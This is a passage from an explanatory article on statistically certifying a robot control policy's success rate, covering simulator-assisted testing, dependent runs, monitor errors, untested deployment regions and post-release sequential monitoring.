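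If the old policy succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 80%, independently of each other, the comparison takes about 64 pairs on average with the ideal fixed bet. If the success rates are 95% and 99%, it takes about 200 pairs, because most pairs end in two successes and don't help tell the policies apart. A policy can win the comparison and still not meet the requirement. With a success rate of 80%, the new policy is clearly better than the old one but far below the robot's threshold of 95%.

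Simulated runs can support real ones if the tester measures how often the two disagree. For each real run, the tester also simulates a run from the same starting position. A real failure either coincides with a simulated failure or it doesn't, so

p_real ≥ p_sim − P(the simulated run succeeds and the real one fails).

Suppose many simulated runs have established that p_sim is 0.99. The tester must then show that the last term is at most 0.04, which takes 74 pairs without such a disagreement. Testing the real robot alone takes 59 runs without a failure, so in this case the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real runs needed.

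The simulator is more useful when failures are common and it predicts them well. Suppose the requirement is only 0.75 and p_sim is 0.80. If the simulator predicts every real failure, 59 pairs of real and simulated runs are enough. Without the simulator, testing a policy with p = 0.80 takes about 430 real runs on average, even with the ideal fixed bet. But slips and passers-by differ between a real run and its simulated counterpart, so even an accurate simulator will rarely predict every failure.

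*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) estimates a new policy's performance from data that another policy collected, for cases where the operator can't risk any real runs.

### When the runs break the assumptions

The 59-run test assumes independent runs. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten, and the robot fails half its runs on wet days and none on dry days, so its overall p is 0.95. If the tester does all 59 runs on one randomly chosen day, the robot passes the test about 90% of the time instead of 4.8%. Spreading 60 runs evenly over six days lowers the chance of passing only to 53%. Doing one run on each of 59 days restores the guarantee if whether the floor is wet one day doesn't affect whether it is wet the next, but the test then takes two months.

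Simulated runs can also depend on one another. If a script reuses the same ten random seeds, 59 runs contain only ten different results, and a policy with p = 0.95 passes 60% of the time. This is easy to catch by counting the distinct runs in the log.

The policy may also change unintentionally. Some training software scales the network's inputs by running averages, and if these keep updating during the test, the policy changes too. Converting the network to lower numerical precision for the robot's onboard computer also creates a slightly different policy. The tester should therefore test the exact version that the operator will install.

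Errors in the monitor, the program or sensor that decides whether a run succeeded, bias the recorded success rate in a predictable way. Suppose all the robot's failures are contacts with hazards and its bumper misses half of them. A policy with p = 0.95 then has a recorded success rate of 0.975 and a 22% chance of recording 59 clean runs in a row. If the miss rate is known, the tester can compensate by requiring 119 clean runs. Otherwise, someone has to check a sample of runs by another method, such as video.

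### A pass under different conditions

A bound on p applies only to the conditions that produced the runs. *ROVER* (2025), which checks robot policies against signal temporal logic, tested a driving policy on 100 runs of the video game Mario Kart. The track was uncluttered and the goal and environment were fixed, so the runs differed only because the policy chose its actions at random. Even if all 100 runs had satisfied a rule, the resulting lower bound of 0.97 would apply only to that uncluttered track.

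In the Racetrack experiments, the tester raised the probability of a failed acceleration from 0.2, the value used in training, to 0.5. On the largest track, the network then matched an optimal policy only near the finishing line. No policy can reach the goal every time at this failure rate, so only the gap between the network and the optimal policy can be attributed to the network.

We can calculate the effect of an untested region without knowing how the policy behaves there. Suppose the robot completes 99 clean runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.97 with 95% confidence. After release, 5% of its starts are in a new wing of the building that the test didn't include. In the worst case, the robot always fails there, so the tester can claim only

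p ≥ 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.92.

More runs from the old starting positions can't solve this. Even a policy that was perfect from those positions would give a bound of exactly 0.95, and no finite test can prove that a policy is perfect. If the untested share is smaller, the tester can compensate with a stricter test, but the number of runs needed grows quickly.

| Share of deployed starts from an untested region | Clean runs needed elsewhere to show p ≥ 0.95 |
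|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 1% | 73 |
| 2% | 97 |
| 3% | 144 |
| 4% | 287 |
| 5% | no number is enough |

### Repairing the guarantee

Testing the missing region usually takes less effort. If the tester can draw starting positions as they will occur in deployment, the ordinary 59-run test is valid again. With stratified starts, the tester tests each region separately and weights the results. If each region gets half of the 5% error level, 20 runs in the new wing and 83 elsewhere, all without a failure, give lower bounds of 0.832 and 0.957 and a weighted bound just above 0.95.

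This takes 44 more runs than the simple test, but it gives a separate bound for the new wing. The operator has to know how often the robot will start there. If the share turns out to be 10% instead of 5%, the overall bound falls to 0.944. The tester can recalculate the bound for any share without more runs.

If testers can't reproduce a change in advance, they can assume a limit on its size. If no starting position is more than twice as common in deployment as in the test, and nothing else changes, the failure rate can at most double. To show a failure rate of at most 5% in deployment, they then need to show at most 2.5% in the test, which takes 119 runs without a failure. This assumption fails for the new wing, because some deployment runs will start there and no test runs did.

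Another way is to limit how much the probability of any event can change between test and deployment. If this limit is 0.02 for whole runs, a policy with p ≥ 0.97 in the test still has p ≥ 0.95 in deployment, and the tester needs 99 clean runs to show p ≥ 0.97. But small errors accumulate over a run. To guarantee a total change of at most 0.02 over 200 steps, the simulator's probabilities must be accurate to about 0.0001 at each step. If the true slip probability is 0.011 instead of 0.010, this simple bound allows a change of up to about 0.18 over the whole run. The actual effect is probably much smaller, but proving that requires knowing how the policy responds to a slip.

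The operator can also keep recording successes and failures after release and use them to track the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that p has fallen to 0.90. The capital starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.947 after each success and by 2 after each failure. If the operator withdraws the robot when the capital reaches 20, a robot that always has p ≥ 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of being withdrawn, however long it works.

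If p is 0.90 from the first day, the alarm comes after about 145 runs on average, when the robot has failed 14 or 15 times. At p = 0.80, it comes after about 31 runs and six failures. A later decline is harder to detect, because a long series of successes leaves the gambler with almost no capital. The operator can start a new gambler each month, but then has to divide the 5% among them or accept more false alarms. Monitoring therefore suits missed deadlines and harmless bumps, but if one failure could injure someone, the operator has to find the weakness before release.
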